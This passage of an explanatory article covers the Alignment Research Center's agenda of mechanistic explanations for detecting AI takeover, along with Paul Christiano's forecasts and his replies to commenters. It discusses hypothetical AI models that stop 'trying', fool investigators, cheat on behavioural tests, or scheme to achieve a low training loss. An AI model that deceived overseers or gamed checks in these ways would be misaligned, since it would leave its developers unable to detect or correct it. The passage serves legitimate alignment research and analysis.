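3. The explanations lead to mechanistic estimates of the quality ARC wants, including answers that sampling could not feasibly provide but that should be easy for someone who understood the model.

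Christiano gave ARC about a 10% chance of achieving all this before broadly superhuman AI made its researchers obsolete. He thought ARC's work over the next few years might reduce the risk of an AI takeover by about a fiftieth, for example from 20% to 19.6%. The 10% estimate is at the low end of the 10–20% that Matolcsi had heard from colleagues by early 2025, though they may have had a different goal in mind. It isn't directly comparable to the 50% Christiano gave in 2021, which was the chance that ELK has a worst-case solution at all.

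It is too early to check his view that a failure could well show within 6 to 12 months, because that period starts in about February 2027. The definition is much more specific than the "major progress" of the 2021 forecast, but its third part depends on what "should be easy" for someone who understands a model. The contest covers none of the three parts, because its networks are untrained.

Christiano said he planned to write more about the agenda over the following months, but nothing had appeared on the Alignment Research Center's blog by mid-November.

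### Objections and replies

One commenter on *Returning to ARC* asked how existing methods could have a 70–80% chance of lasting until superhuman AI when Christiano himself said they had not aligned current models. Christiano replied that by "break down" he meant that developers could no longer get competitive work from an AI without it taking over. He said that current methods had not reached that point and that developers could push them much further. He called this one of the main arguments against working at ARC, since a takeover could easily result from developers using workable methods badly. The commenter still doubted that any current technique could scale much further.

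Another asked what use an explanation of a chess program would be if nobody could read it. Christiano answered that the estimated chance of winning would fall in positions where the program had stopped "trying" to win, because the explanation has to capture whatever makes trying lead to wins. This would happen even though the explanation would never contain a statement that the program was not trying. Developers could likewise estimate the chance that an investigation of some incident would find something horribly wrong, and that estimate should jump when a model began trying to take over.

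This would not work if the AI could also fool the investigators. Christiano suggested asking what people would find if they shut down every AI and investigated at the most revealing moment. He thought being able to answer such questions would give ARC most of what it wanted, but called it "still far from bulletproof". ELK had begun with the philosophical problem of how to refer to the causes of what people observe, and not only to the observations. Christiano wrote that ARC would eventually have to return to that problem.

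A third commenter argued that no explanation of a model's computation could reveal whether the model was aligned. The same action, the commenter said, may be helpful in one setting and manipulative in another, depending on what people wanted and what happens next, and the weights don't contain that information. Christiano did not answer this directly, but he told someone else that ARC would first explain purely computational behaviour, where every term has an exact definition, and then observable behaviour, where definitions are still fairly simple. He had some ideas for hidden facts, such as the presence of a diamond, but "far from a complete story".

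The same person had asked why a model that cheats on tests of its behaviour would not learn to cheat on the explanation too. Christiano replied that a loss based on the model's mechanism, unlike a test of its behaviour, could penalise a plan to behave differently after training. ARC would still check any such method against imagined cases, including a scheming model that tries to get a low loss, much as a breaker would have done in 2021.

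Others asked whether the plan would work for AI systems that keep learning after deployment or interact with one another over long periods, and whether compact explanations of how models work would help developers build more powerful models. Christiano had not replied to either question.
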